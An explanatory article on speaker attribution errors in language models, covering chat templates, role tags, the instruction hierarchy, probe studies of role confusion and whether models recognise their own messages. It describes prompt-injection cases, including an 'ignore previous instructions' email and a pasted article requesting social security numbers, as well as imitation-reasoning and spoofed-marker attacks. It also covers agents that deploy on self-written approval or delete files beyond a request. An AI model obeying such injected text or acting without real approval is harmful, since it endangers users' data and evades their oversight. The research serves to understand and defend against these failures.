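# Speaker attribution errors in language models: mistaking who said what in dialogue and multi-agent systems

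## What speaker attribution errors are and how a model is told who is speaking

A large language model reads text and predicts what comes next. When it works as a chatbot or an agent, it reads a conversation written by the developer who built the product, the user, the tools the product calls, sometimes other models, and the model itself, whose earlier replies are included in its input. A speaker attribution error occurs when a model treats words as coming from someone other than their actual source. For example, it may mistake its own suggestion for the user's order, or a sentence on a web page for the user's request.

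In an ordinary chat, a speaker attribution error mostly leads to an odd reply. Errors can do more harm in agents, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines as models that direct their own processes and tool use when accomplishing a task. An agent may send emails, delete files or release software, so it matters more whose wishes it is carrying out.

Suppose Dana runs a small online shop and asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the checkout page. The agent's developer has instructed it to release nothing without the user's approval. The agent finds the fault, changes four lines, runs the tests and reads the project's public discussion page in case it has missed something. A second agent reviews the change. The coding agent then tells Dana that the fix is ready and asks whether to deploy it, which would put it live on the shop. The sentence "yes, deploy it" appears somewhere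 in the record of the job.

If Dana typed that sentence, the agent should deploy. If the model kept generating after its own question and wrote the answer itself, nobody has approved anything, and the agent should stop and wait. If the sentence comes from the discussion page, a stranger wrote it, perhaps months ago and about some other change, so the agent might mention it to Dana but should not act on it. If the reviewing agent sent it, it is a favourable review, and it counts as approval only if Dana or the developer gave the reviewer the power to approve releases. The wording is the same in each case, so the agent cannot decide what to do from the sentence alone.

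### One string with many authors

Dana sees the exchange in a window, with each message in its own box, but the model receives a single string of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that this string is all a model has to go on apart from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Deleting a turn removes that exchange from the model's past, and rewriting one of its replies gives it a different memory. People can tell their own thoughts from another person's speech because the two arrive by different channels, whereas a model receives everything through one channel.

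For Dana's job, the string would run roughly like this. The system message contains the developer's rule, "Release nothing without the user's approval", between an opening and a closing marker. The user's turn, marked the same way, contains Dana's words, "The checkout page fails on large orders, please fix it". A marker for the assistant, which is the model's own part, precedes a request to run the tests, and a marker for a tool precedes the result, "48 tests passed". The assistant's request for the discussion page follows in the same way, and the page, forty comments long, appears inside one tool message. The reviewer's message comes next, under whichever marker the developer chose for it. The string ends with the assistant's question, "The fix is ready. Shall I deploy it?"

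If Dana answers now, her three words are added to the string between a marker that opens the user's turn and one that closes it. The same three words on the discussion page would appear earlier in the string, between two other comments, with no marker of their own. The nearest marker showing where they came from would be the one that opened the tool message, possibly thousands of words before them.

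The fixed format that turns a list of messages into such a string is the chat template. Each message starts out as a small record with several fields. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, these include the content, the role, which specifies the source of the message, and sometimes a recipient, such as the name of a tool. A role is the slot a message occupies. OpenAI lists system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and models that reason before they answer have a further slot for the reasoning. The template writes the role into the string as a role tag, a set of special tokens that mark where the message begins and ends and which role it has. (Tokens are the units, words or pieces of words, in which a model reads and writes.)

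Users cannot normally produce these special tokens by typing. Ye and colleagues explain that if someone types a reasoning tag into Claude, the software cleans the input, and the model may receive a word between ordinary angle brackets instead of the real tag. The tags are evidence of who is speaking only because the provider's software writes them and the author of a web page cannot.

People first typed the tags by hand. In 2020, someone who asked GPT-3 "What is 1+1?" might get back "What is 2+2?", since a list of sums is a plausible continuation. So people typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, and the model, whose training text included plenty of dialogue, filled in an answer. With ChatGPT, software began inserting the tags. The tool and reasoning roles came later. According to Ye and colleagues, each was added to meet an immediate engineering need, without much of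 an overall plan.

A model generates its reply one token at a time, and nothing in that procedure makes it stop, so it has to learn when to stop from training. Each reply in the training data ends with an end-of-turn token, and the model learns to produce that token when a reply is complete. The harness is the program that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and passes on its output. It stops generation when the end-of-turn token appears. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result as a new message with the tool role and starts the model again. If the reply is for Dana, the harness displays it and waits. If the token doesn't appear, or the harness doesn't act on it, the model keeps predicting text. The most likely text after a question is an answer, so a model that has just asked Dana a question may go on to write Dana's answer.

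OpenAI states that the application always sets the role, while the model generates the content and the signal that its turn is over. In normal operation, then, a model cannot put the user's tag on its own words. It can still write words that sound like the user's inside its own message, and it can misread the tags when it receives the conversation as input.

Training prepares the model for one part in the conversation. OpenAI writes that it designs its models to play a single participant, the assistant. The usual method is to let the model read whole conversations but to train it mainly on the assistant's turns. For a conversation of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

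L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The factor mₜ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's turns, including the end-of-turn token, and 0 for the rest. The user's words and the tool's words thus inform the prediction without ever being its target. Nothing in the formula asks who wrote a given token. A model can do well on it by relying on the tags, or on how the text sounds, or on some mixture, because in ordinary conversations the two nearly always agree.

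Even a correct tag identifies a channel and not necessarily an author. OpenAI lets developers send assistant messages that the model never generated, and describes the user role as a place for end users' input "or a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The user's own message may also contain other people's words. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. All of this arrives under the user's tag. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the request and ask whether the user meant it.

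OpenAI's list also has no role for a second agent or a second user. Messages from Dana's reviewer have to be sent as user messages or tool output, and the reviewer's name, if it is given at all, has to go in the text. Developers of multi-agent systems have to choose between these two options, and the choice affects how much weight the model gives the reviewer's words.

### What each role may ask for

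According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a role encodes how much privilege the text has, as well as who is speaking, how to interpret the text and what to generate next. The model should use content under a tool tag to inform its answer, but should never obey it. The reasoning role is unusual because it gives no authority to anyone outside the model, yet the model has to rely on it. Reasoning would be useless if the model had to work out its conclusions again every time.

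The intended ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). In their example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains a friendly greeting followed by an order to ignore previous instructions and forward every email in the inbox. A model that gives all text the same authority may comply. The researchers compare this to a computer on which every program runs with the full powers of the operating system, and they propose levels of privilege like those that operating systems use.

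Wallace and colleagues say a model should still follow lower-level instructions, but only those that fit the purpose of the higher levels. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should do so. If the customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore that request, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. They were stricter about tool output, and treated every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use as one to ignore.

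Wallace and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave this way on synthetic examples. When an example contained unwanted instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them. They report that defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 percent. Robustness to jailbreaks, attacks meant to break a model's safety training, improved by more than 30 percent, though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the scheme to five levels, describes their work as the first attempt to solve the problem by training.

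OpenAI has since built the ranking into its chain of command, and changed it in one respect that matters for speaker attribution.

| Role | Wallace and colleagues (2024) | OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| System | Highest privilege; the application developer writes it | Above developers and users; only OpenAI writes it |
| Developer | No separate role | Above users |
| User | Medium | Below developers |
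| Assistant (the model's own output) | Lower | No authority |
| Tool | Lowest | No authority |

The 2024 ranking placed the model's own output above tool output. The later ranking gives no authority to either, or to quotations or untrusted text inside other messages. Under this rule, a "yes, deploy it" that the model wrote has no more authority than the same words in a stranger's comment.

A user can still delegate authority, for example by telling the agent to follow the instructions on a company's internal wiki, but that authority is limited. If the page contains directions to switch off two-factor authentication, OpenAI wants the agent to check with the user first. The agent should also ask before taking any potentially harmful action when the origin of an instruction is unclear. An agent that hands work to sub-agents must keep them within the scope its user agreed to, and only the original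 user or developer can widen that scope. Under these rules, Dana's reviewer could not grant the release on its own authority.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged from the previous version. A new note bars the model from evading a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, the model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and inferred preferences should not override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. This is close to a rule against speaker attribution errors, at least between the user and the model.

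Anthropic organises its rules around "principals", the parties whose instructions and interests Claude should weigh. These are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. A web page is not a principal, and another agent does not become one merely by taking part in the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed rules than OpenAI's document does. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. This approach may handle unforeseen cases better, but it depends on knowing who is speaking just as much as a fixed ranking does.

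The labels therefore matter for security. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to favour privileged roles even from data that nobody designed to teach this, because the assistant in recorded conversations nearly always does what the system message asks. Once a harness tags text as privileged, the model's training inclines it to follow that text, whoever wrote it.

### Kinds of error

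It helps to sort the errors by where the words came from and where the model places them.

| Error | Actual source | Source the model assigns | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words given to the user | The model | The user | The agent writes "yes, deploy it" in a progress note and later cites it as Dana's order |
| User's turn written by the model | The model | The user | The model asks its question and goes straight on to write Dana's reply |
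| Tool text given the user's authority | Whoever wrote the page or file | The user | A comment on the discussion page sets off the release |
| Partner's role taken as one's own | Another agent | The model itself | The coding agent starts to act as the reviewer and approves its own change |
| One participant's words given to another | One person or agent | A different one | Dana's colleague answers in a shared channel and the agent credits Dana |

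The first two errors in the table are easy to confuse. A model writes the user's turn during generation, when it fails to stop. It attributes its own words to the user when reading, and those words may have been a proper part of its own message. The first error can lead to the second. If the model writes Dana's answer inside its own turn, the harness stores it under the assistant's tag, but the model may still read it as Dana's on the next pass. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern of this kind in Claude, which has produced text that sounds like a user's command and then treated it as a real instruction in later turns.

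Obeying tool text is the error that attackers try to cause. In indirect prompt injection, they place instructions in a web page, file or other tool output so that an agent will obey them. The other errors can occur without an attacker.

Three of the five errors attribute someone else's words to the user. Most of the danger comes from errors of this kind, because the user's role is the one that grants permission. If the agent had made the opposite mistake and treated Dana's real approval as a stranger's comment, the shop would only have got its repair a little late.

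### Failures that look similar

Inventing a fact is different from misattributing a statement. If the agent reports that 48 tests passed when it never ran them, its statement is false, but it has not mistaken one speaker for another. The two errors are harder to separate when the invented fact is about what somebody said. Suppose the agent writes "as you approved earlier" when no approval appears anywhere in the string. It has invented the approval. If it then acts on its own sentence as though Dana had given permission, it has also attributed its own words to the user. Finding out how such a case began requires the full string, because the chat window may leave out tool calls and reasoning.

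A model can also be wrong about which company made it. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) examined 27 models, in part by asking them questions such as "Who are you?", and found that seven misstated their origin or identity. In one case they cite, Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin. The researchers attributed the errors to hallucination, the production of false statements, rather than copying, because these models' outputs differed enough from those of other models. A model that makes this mistake may still correctly track who said what in a conversation.

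An agent can also stretch an instruction the user did give. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant knows who spoke but misunderstands the request. The 2025 document put this under the same heading, misaligned goals, as obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website. The 2026 version, in Mowshowitz's summary, gives third-party manipulation its own category. That seems better because the remedies differ. Asking what the user meant would have saved the files, but an agent that has mistaken a stranger for the user may see nothing to ask about. In practice, the two errors can look alike from outside because they can leave Dana's shop in the same state. An agent that deploys because "Dana would surely want this live" has overstepped, while one that deploys because it wrongly believes "Dana told me to put this live" has misattributed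 the instruction.

Obedience to tool output is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that follows an order from a web page may have mistaken it for the user's, or it may have correctly registered that the text came from a tool and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues note that the agent's output alone cannot separate these explanations, so they built role probes, simple classifiers that identify from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to a piece of text.

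## How models infer the speaker from labels and from style

A model could identify the role of any piece of text by looking back to the last special token that opened a message and reading the role word after it, such as "user" or "tool". Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer with only two layers can follow this rule. Large models have ample capacity to do so, but experiments on their activations and behaviour suggest that they often rely on other cues instead, especially the style of the text.

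### Reading a role from activations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. A linear probe predicts some property of the token from a weighted sum of those numbers. Ordinary chats provide text with known roles for training a probe to predict roles, but each role has both its own tags and its own style. User messages have user tags and tend to be questions or requests, while reasoning has reasoning tags and reads like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on chats could therefore succeed by detecting the effect of the tag or the style, and its accuracy would not show which.

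Ye and colleagues avoided this by giving every role the same text. For each model, they took 250 non-conversational passages from web crawls and wrapped each one in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. A phrase like "Beginners BBQ Class!" appears five times in the probe's training data, and only the tags differ. Some templates put the reasoning inside the assistant's message, before the answer, which would have pushed the assistant copies further along in the string. They shifted the other copies by the same amount so that the probe could not use position either. They also excluded the activations of the tags.

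The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, fitted separately at each layer. If hₜ is the activation at token t, the token's score for a role is

P(role | hₜ) = exp(w_role · hₜ + b_role) / Σᵣ exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ)

where the w and b terms are fitted weights and the sum runs over all the roles under test. A high user score means that the token's activation resembles those that user tags produce on neutral text. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which it had never seen in training.

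### The same words under different tags

Their worked example is a gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The user asks how to grow tomatoes, then whether a beginner in Austin, Texas should grow them indoors or outside. The transcript also includes the model's reasoning before each answer. With the correct tags, the reasoning scores an average of 85% for the reasoning role, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers.

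The researchers then deleted every tag and ran the text through the model again. The reasoning still scored 83% as reasoning, even though the probe had learned only how tags affect activations. Finally, they wrapped the whole transcript in user tags. The reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, and the model's earlier answers, which were also inside the user tags, scored 92% as assistant text.

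The probe could not have learned to use style, because style did not vary with role in its training data. So text that sounds like reasoning must produce activations in the model itself that are similar to those reasoning tags produce. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that the model treats text as belonging to the role it sounds like rather than the role on its tag. They argue that style and tags affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

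They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations from two public collections. Each model first regenerated the assistant's replies, so that the assistant text would be in its own style. The researchers then put each conversation under tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. These are the scores for the text that users had written:

| Model | User score under user tags | User score under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
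|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags lower every model's user score, but only by 3 to 12 points. The last column would be close to 100% if tags determined the speaker. Text in the assistant's style kept an assistant score of 85 to 98% under tool tags. Style had more influence than the tags from the early layers, and later layers did not correct this. Based on these figures, a comment on Dana's discussion page that reads like a request would produce activations much like those of Dana's own messages.

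Rewording imitation reasoning to remove its style, while keeping its argument, cut its success in getting models to comply with harmful requests from 61% to 10%. This is causal evidence that style changes what a model does, which scores alone don't show. Ye and colleagues add that imitation reasoning now mostly fails on the leading closed models. They think these models have learned to treat anything that looks like reasoning, including their own, as unreliable, and still do not identify the role correctly.

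### Position and plain-text claims

Style is one of several cues that shift these scores, and position is another. To test this, Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt about 100 tokens in. The system score was near 100% for the untagged text at the beginning and fell almost steadily after that. The real system prompt scored only about 5%, despite its correct tag.

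Stating plainly who is speaking also influences which speaker a model infers. The researchers placed the same command inside 212 frames, some of which named a source for it. Frames that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by user score. The user score also predicts which injected commands an agent will carry out.

Style, position and declarations all affect probe scores, but the evidence does not show that they are interchangeable. The position result concerns the system role, while the style results concern the user, assistant and reasoning roles. The position and declaration tests used only gpt-oss-20b. That model's format requires a standard system prompt at the start of every conversation, which may have made position an unusually reliable cue. Ye and colleagues say that training on system prompts varies widely between models, and they leave other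 models to future work.

### Swapping instructions between roles

Other researchers have studied the question without examining the model's internals, by moving an instruction from one role to another and observing the output. Ye and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both did this in 2025 and found that the output often stayed the same.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user's text was the material for it. One task was to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical. If the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", the model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than speculate about immortality. The training examples contained no attacks, so the model could not do well on attacks by memorizing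 them.

Training appeared to make the model much safer, raising its success rate against one set of attacks from 10% to 90%. But the model still failed some easy cases, such as a user's request for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks system messages had given it in training. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the system and user texts, and the model's output barely changed. It had learned to carry out certain types of task, whichever role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the model's success rate from 33% to 96% on one test of resisting attempts to extract the system prompt.

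They then found a second shortcut. Placing harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction made the model much more likely to obey the user over that instruction. The same sentences had less effect when placed after it. To separate the effect of distance from that of meaning, the researchers inserted empty tokens and, in another test, changed only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. Both changes made the system instruction less effective, which showed that the model gave priority to whatever came first. Though it comes from a different model, after special training, this finding agrees with the later probe result on position.

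Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 before and after training it on data built like Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy data. The system message restricted which requests the model should answer, and an added sentence told it to ignore those restrictions. Before this training, the model refused 100% of requests when that sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. Afterward, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%. A system message has the authority to lift its own restrictions, so training meant to teach the model how roles rank had made it less sensitive to which role gave the instruction.

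More recent experiments show that roles affect behaviour, though not always in the intended direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as JSON against plain prose, and tried each requirement in the system message and in the user message. Compared with a control that put both requirements in one user message, the system role raised compliance by 19 to 45 percentage points in three of eight models and lowered it by 15 to 29 points in three others. It had almost no effect in the remaining two, one of which, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role in its template.

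That control changes more than the role, because it also puts two instructions into one message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its role and the text label naming its source, over nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. Putting the instructions in separate messages lowered that rate by 20 to 61 percentage points. Some of the negative effects that Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured may therefore come from splitting the message.

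Laddha and colleagues isolated the effect of the role more cleanly. They put the same instruction, labelled as the operator's policy, at the start of the conversation in either the real system or developer message or a user message. In tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, the instruction won less often in the real system or developer message, by 6 to 49 points, in every model and with thinking on or off. These models did respond to the change of role, but in the opposite direction from the one the instruction hierarchy prescribes. Ye and colleagues' explanation for the earlier swapping results, that models never perceive the swap, therefore cannot be right in general.

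The two studies also suggest that a role score does not always predict which text a model obeys. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave early text a high system score, and both gpt-oss models usually followed a policy placed first. The Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message. Neither study measured system scores in the Qwen 3 models, but if early text scores high there too, the score has little effect on which message they follow.

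### How training allows the shortcuts

Wang and colleagues suspect that the usual format marks roles too weakly. A few tokens at the start of a message distinguish it from the next, while thousands of tokens inside it carry hints of style and subject. Edelman and colleagues give a more exact account by comparing three rules a model might learn. They work out what each rule would do if a tool message contained text in a user's style, ordinary text imitating the markers that separate messages, or both.

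| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Read the role word after any marker, real or imitation | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the role word after real special tokens only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The content rule can be written as a weighted average of log(D_u(x) / D_t(x)) over the tokens x in a text, where D_u(x) and D_t(x) are the frequencies of x in user and tool messages. A positive average indicates that the user wrote the text. When the text has enough tokens clearly typical of one source, this rule is nearly always right in ordinary conversation. The two marker rules give the same output unless the text contains an imitation marker, so training on data without such markers does not favor the safe version.

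Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations to see which rules it would learn. Each kind of message drew its tokens from a different distribution. After basic training, the model attended mostly to nearby content and misattributed user-like tokens in tool messages. The researchers then trained it on such cases with the correct responses. It began attending to role words and handled the misleading content well, but it also began treating imitation markers as real, which it had not done before.

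Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B gave a similar result. Training against misleading content raised the model's accuracy on a few kinds of imitation marker, to at most 36.2%, but not on imitations of Qwen's own format. Training against imitation markers did not protect the model against misleading content. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that training a model out of one shortcut tends to expose another.

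Edelman and colleagues also tested commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. They showed each model a conversation, quoted a few words that occurred only once in it, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, a single message contained the text of several real messages by different speakers. In the other, the text was random web material surrounded by imitation markers, so style gave no clue. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash made almost no errors with misleading content but failed on the imitation markers. So the dominance of style that Ye and colleagues found does not hold for every model, and Edelman and colleagues caution that one model may use different cues in different contexts.

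### When tags have a strong effect

Tags should matter most when style reveals little about the speaker. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same claim, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a system memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these changes significantly raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the error. The gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

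Changing a claim's role also puts new boundaries around it, so Chen and colleagues tested the two effects separately on arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-72B. The model flagged the error in 16.7% of cases when the claim stayed in its reasoning, 40% when a second copy had neutral markup around it, and 70% when the copy was in the system memory block. Repeating the claim inside the reasoning added only 6.7 points, so the gain did not come from repetition alone. Part of the rise from 40% to 70% came from the word "memory", since the model flagged the error less often when the copy had a nonsense label in the same system role.

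Each condition had only 30 problems, which the researchers chose because the model did not correct itself on them unprompted. The score counted explicit rejections of the claim, and final answers improved little. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore tags. It is more consistent with the probe data than it may seem, because a bare sum has no style that suggests a user or a tool. The web passages that Ye and colleagues used for training were similarly neutral, and the probes could identify the tags well on those passages.

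### What a linear probe can show

A probe's scores for all roles add up to 100%, with no option for "none of these", so it has to assign even untagged text to the listed roles. A reasoning score of 85% describes how the classifier divides the activations, and does not mean that the model is 85% sure who wrote the text. The gardening example is a favourable case. Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested separated user from assistant text well along linear directions, but that fewer did so for reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b separated all roles especially well.

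Edelman and colleagues call the original probes inconsistent and attribute this to training on single messages. They trained their own probes on whole mock conversations filled with random tokens. These probes almost perfectly separated clean tool messages from ones containing text that posed as the user's, and did better than the best of more than 100 versions of the original design. They also support the main finding, since they too show models assigning part of a tool message to the user. When asked directly who had sent each part, two models gave answers consistent with this. They misattributed a passage when it had succeeded in passing as the user's, and otherwise did not.

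A model may not use the signal that a probe reads. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command either as a request to execute or as part of a note to summarise. All the text was inside user messages, so the command's "role" was what the user wanted done with it. A probe could tell the two roles apart even when the researchers reversed the usual link between quotation marks and role. It scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51.

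Yu and colleagues then edited activations in Qwen-2.5-7B along the direction that separated the two roles. Editing layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, but editing layers 18 to 22 changed 82 to 98% of its choices. So the fact that a role can be read from a layer does not show that the model acts on it there. The result in the later layers is also ambiguous, because the edit swapped values between two genuine requests, one for the weather and one for a sum. The direction therefore probably carried information about the task as well as the role.

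Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that predicted with 97% accuracy whether the model would follow the system message or the user when the two conflicted. The type of conflict and the phrasing alone were enough to reach 80%. Three standard ways of fitting a probe gave very different directions. Editing activations along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 13% to 16%, while another direction, the average of four separate probes, raised it to 53%. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to cause, so the rewording experiment is better evidence for role confusion than any probe score.

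The scores do help predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues applied their probes to 160 conflicts between system and user instructions. The ratio of the system score to the user score predicted which instruction the model would follow at 0.74 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They found that successful injections were easier to distinguish from harmless text than failed ones were. They call their work an adaptation rather than a strict reproduction because they measured resemblance to the system role instead of the user role.

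The original probe study covered four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For the leading closed models, the public evidence comes only from their answers and actions. Models also may not all represent speakers in the same way. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that some chat models have a self-index, an internal difference that marks a message as the model's own, but others don't.

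## Whether a model can recognise its own earlier messages

When Dana's agent rereads its question "Shall I deploy it?", it might identify the question as its own by the assistant's tag or by recognising its own writing style. The tag gives the message's role, while the style is a clue to who wrote it. The two can conflict, for instance when a developer has put words into the assistant's turn.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, a team at the University of Sydney studied how 25 open-weight models from 14 developers respond to the tag. The researchers ask whether a model can tell what belongs to its own role from what comes from outside, not whether it experiences anything. They distinguish two levels of this ability, based on examples from biology. At the lower level, a singing cricket damps its response to its own chirps, and nearly all animals do something similar with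 signals they cause themselves. At the higher level, far fewer species recognise themselves in a mirror. In a language model, the lower level is the self-index, and the higher level is the ability to say which messages are its own.

### The same text in three roles

The study used 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as an account of three entries on a ledger page. None contained "I", "you", a role name or an instruction. The study used each model's chat template to format each text as an assistant, user or system message at the start of a conversation. Since the wording never changed, any difference in the activations had to come from how the template marked the message.

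The researchers describe the activations as a sum:

h ≈ c + 1[r = A]u + ε

Here h is the model's activation at one token of the text in one layer, and r is the role of the message. The term c comes from the content, which is the same in all three versions. The expression 1[r = A] equals 1 in an assistant message and 0 otherwise, so the offset u, called the self-index, appears only in the model's own messages. The last term, ε, covers everything else, including any difference between user and system messages. If u is large compared with ε, the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version lies farther from both.

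The team expected every model that recognises its own messages to have the index u, because a model without it has no basis for recognising them. They also expected some models with u to fail to recognise their messages, because a model may not use u when asked who wrote something.

They looked for the index in three ways. The first is geometric. If D is the distance between two versions of a text at a given layer, the ratio

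R_A = D_US / ½(D_AU + D_AS)

is small when the assistant version (A) lies far from both the user version (U) and the system version (S). A layer carries the index if this ratio is smaller than the matching ratios for the user and system roles in at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model has the index if some layer beyond the first third of its depth carries it. In Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, all 64 layers met the criterion, and did so in every test text.

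The second measure compares the model's next-token predictions at each point in the text, without asking the model any questions. In models that recognise their own messages, moving a text from a user message to an assistant message changed these predictions about five times as much as moving it from a user message to a system message. In models without the index, the move to an assistant message changed them about half as much as the move to a system message. In theory, the size of this effect should grow roughly as 1/R_A². The 25 models ranked in nearly the same order on both quantities (a correlation of 0.94), though the effect grew somewhat more slowly than predicted.

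The third measure is how well the difference persists through the message. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others was 99% as large in the last third of the text as in the first. The figure was 50% for the difference between the user and system versions, and 39% for the difference made by changing one ordinary word before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". The texts were only about 60 tokens long, so it is unknown whether the assistant version would stay distinct over the thousands of tokens in an agent's longer messages.

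### Which models recognise their messages

The researchers then asked each model whether the AI assistant, the user or the system wrote the message before the question. Without reasoning first, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the assistant, with probability 0.77 for messages in the assistant role and at most 0.07 for messages in the other roles. A model counted as recognising its messages if this probability was at least 10 percentage points higher for the assistant role than for the others.

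Of the 25 models, 13 had a self-index and seven of those recognised their own messages. Six had the index without recognition, and 12 had neither. If the two levels were unrelated, all seven would fall among the 13 with a probability of only 0.004. That figure treats the models as independent, although the seven include two from the Qwen3.8 series and two from the gpt-oss series. These examples show how much the results vary:

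| Model | Layers with the index on the text | "You" for its own role | "You" for another role, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 64 of 64 | 77% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 20 of 24 | 78% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, reasoning | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, no reasoning | 40 of 40 | 55% | 54% |
| phi-4, no reasoning | 35 of 40 | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 6 of 64, all early | 6% | 11% |

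EXAONE passes the test but labels five of every six messages in its own role as not its own. GLM-4.6V-Flash has the index at every layer but still labels about half of all messages as its own, regardless of role. Reasoning helped some models that had the index, raising Qwen3.8-27B to 96%, but it did not enable models without the index to recognise their own messages.

The outcome also depends on where the message appears in the conversation. When the test message answered a user's request, as in an ordinary chat, Google's Gemma-4-31B had an index and recognised its messages. When the message came first, it had no index and did not recognise them. Five of the 17 models tested with the request first recognised their messages, and again all of those that did had the index.

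Formatting matters too. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message. When the researchers left that block out, the probability of "you" without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the index disappeared from all but nine early layers. Without reasoning, the model therefore relies heavily on the block as well as the word "assistant" in the tag. Hiding the two extra tokens that gpt-oss-20b's template adds had a smaller effect, lowering its claims from 77% to 61%.

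All seven models that recognised their messages in the main test have templates that add such formatting. The team points out that phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the index without this formatting, but neither recognises its messages. Gemma's result in the ordinary chat order is better evidence that a model can recognise its messages without extra formatting. The researchers conjecture that training inside an agent harness creates the index, because Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the index. However, those two models' templates also lack the empty reasoning block, so training is not the only difference.

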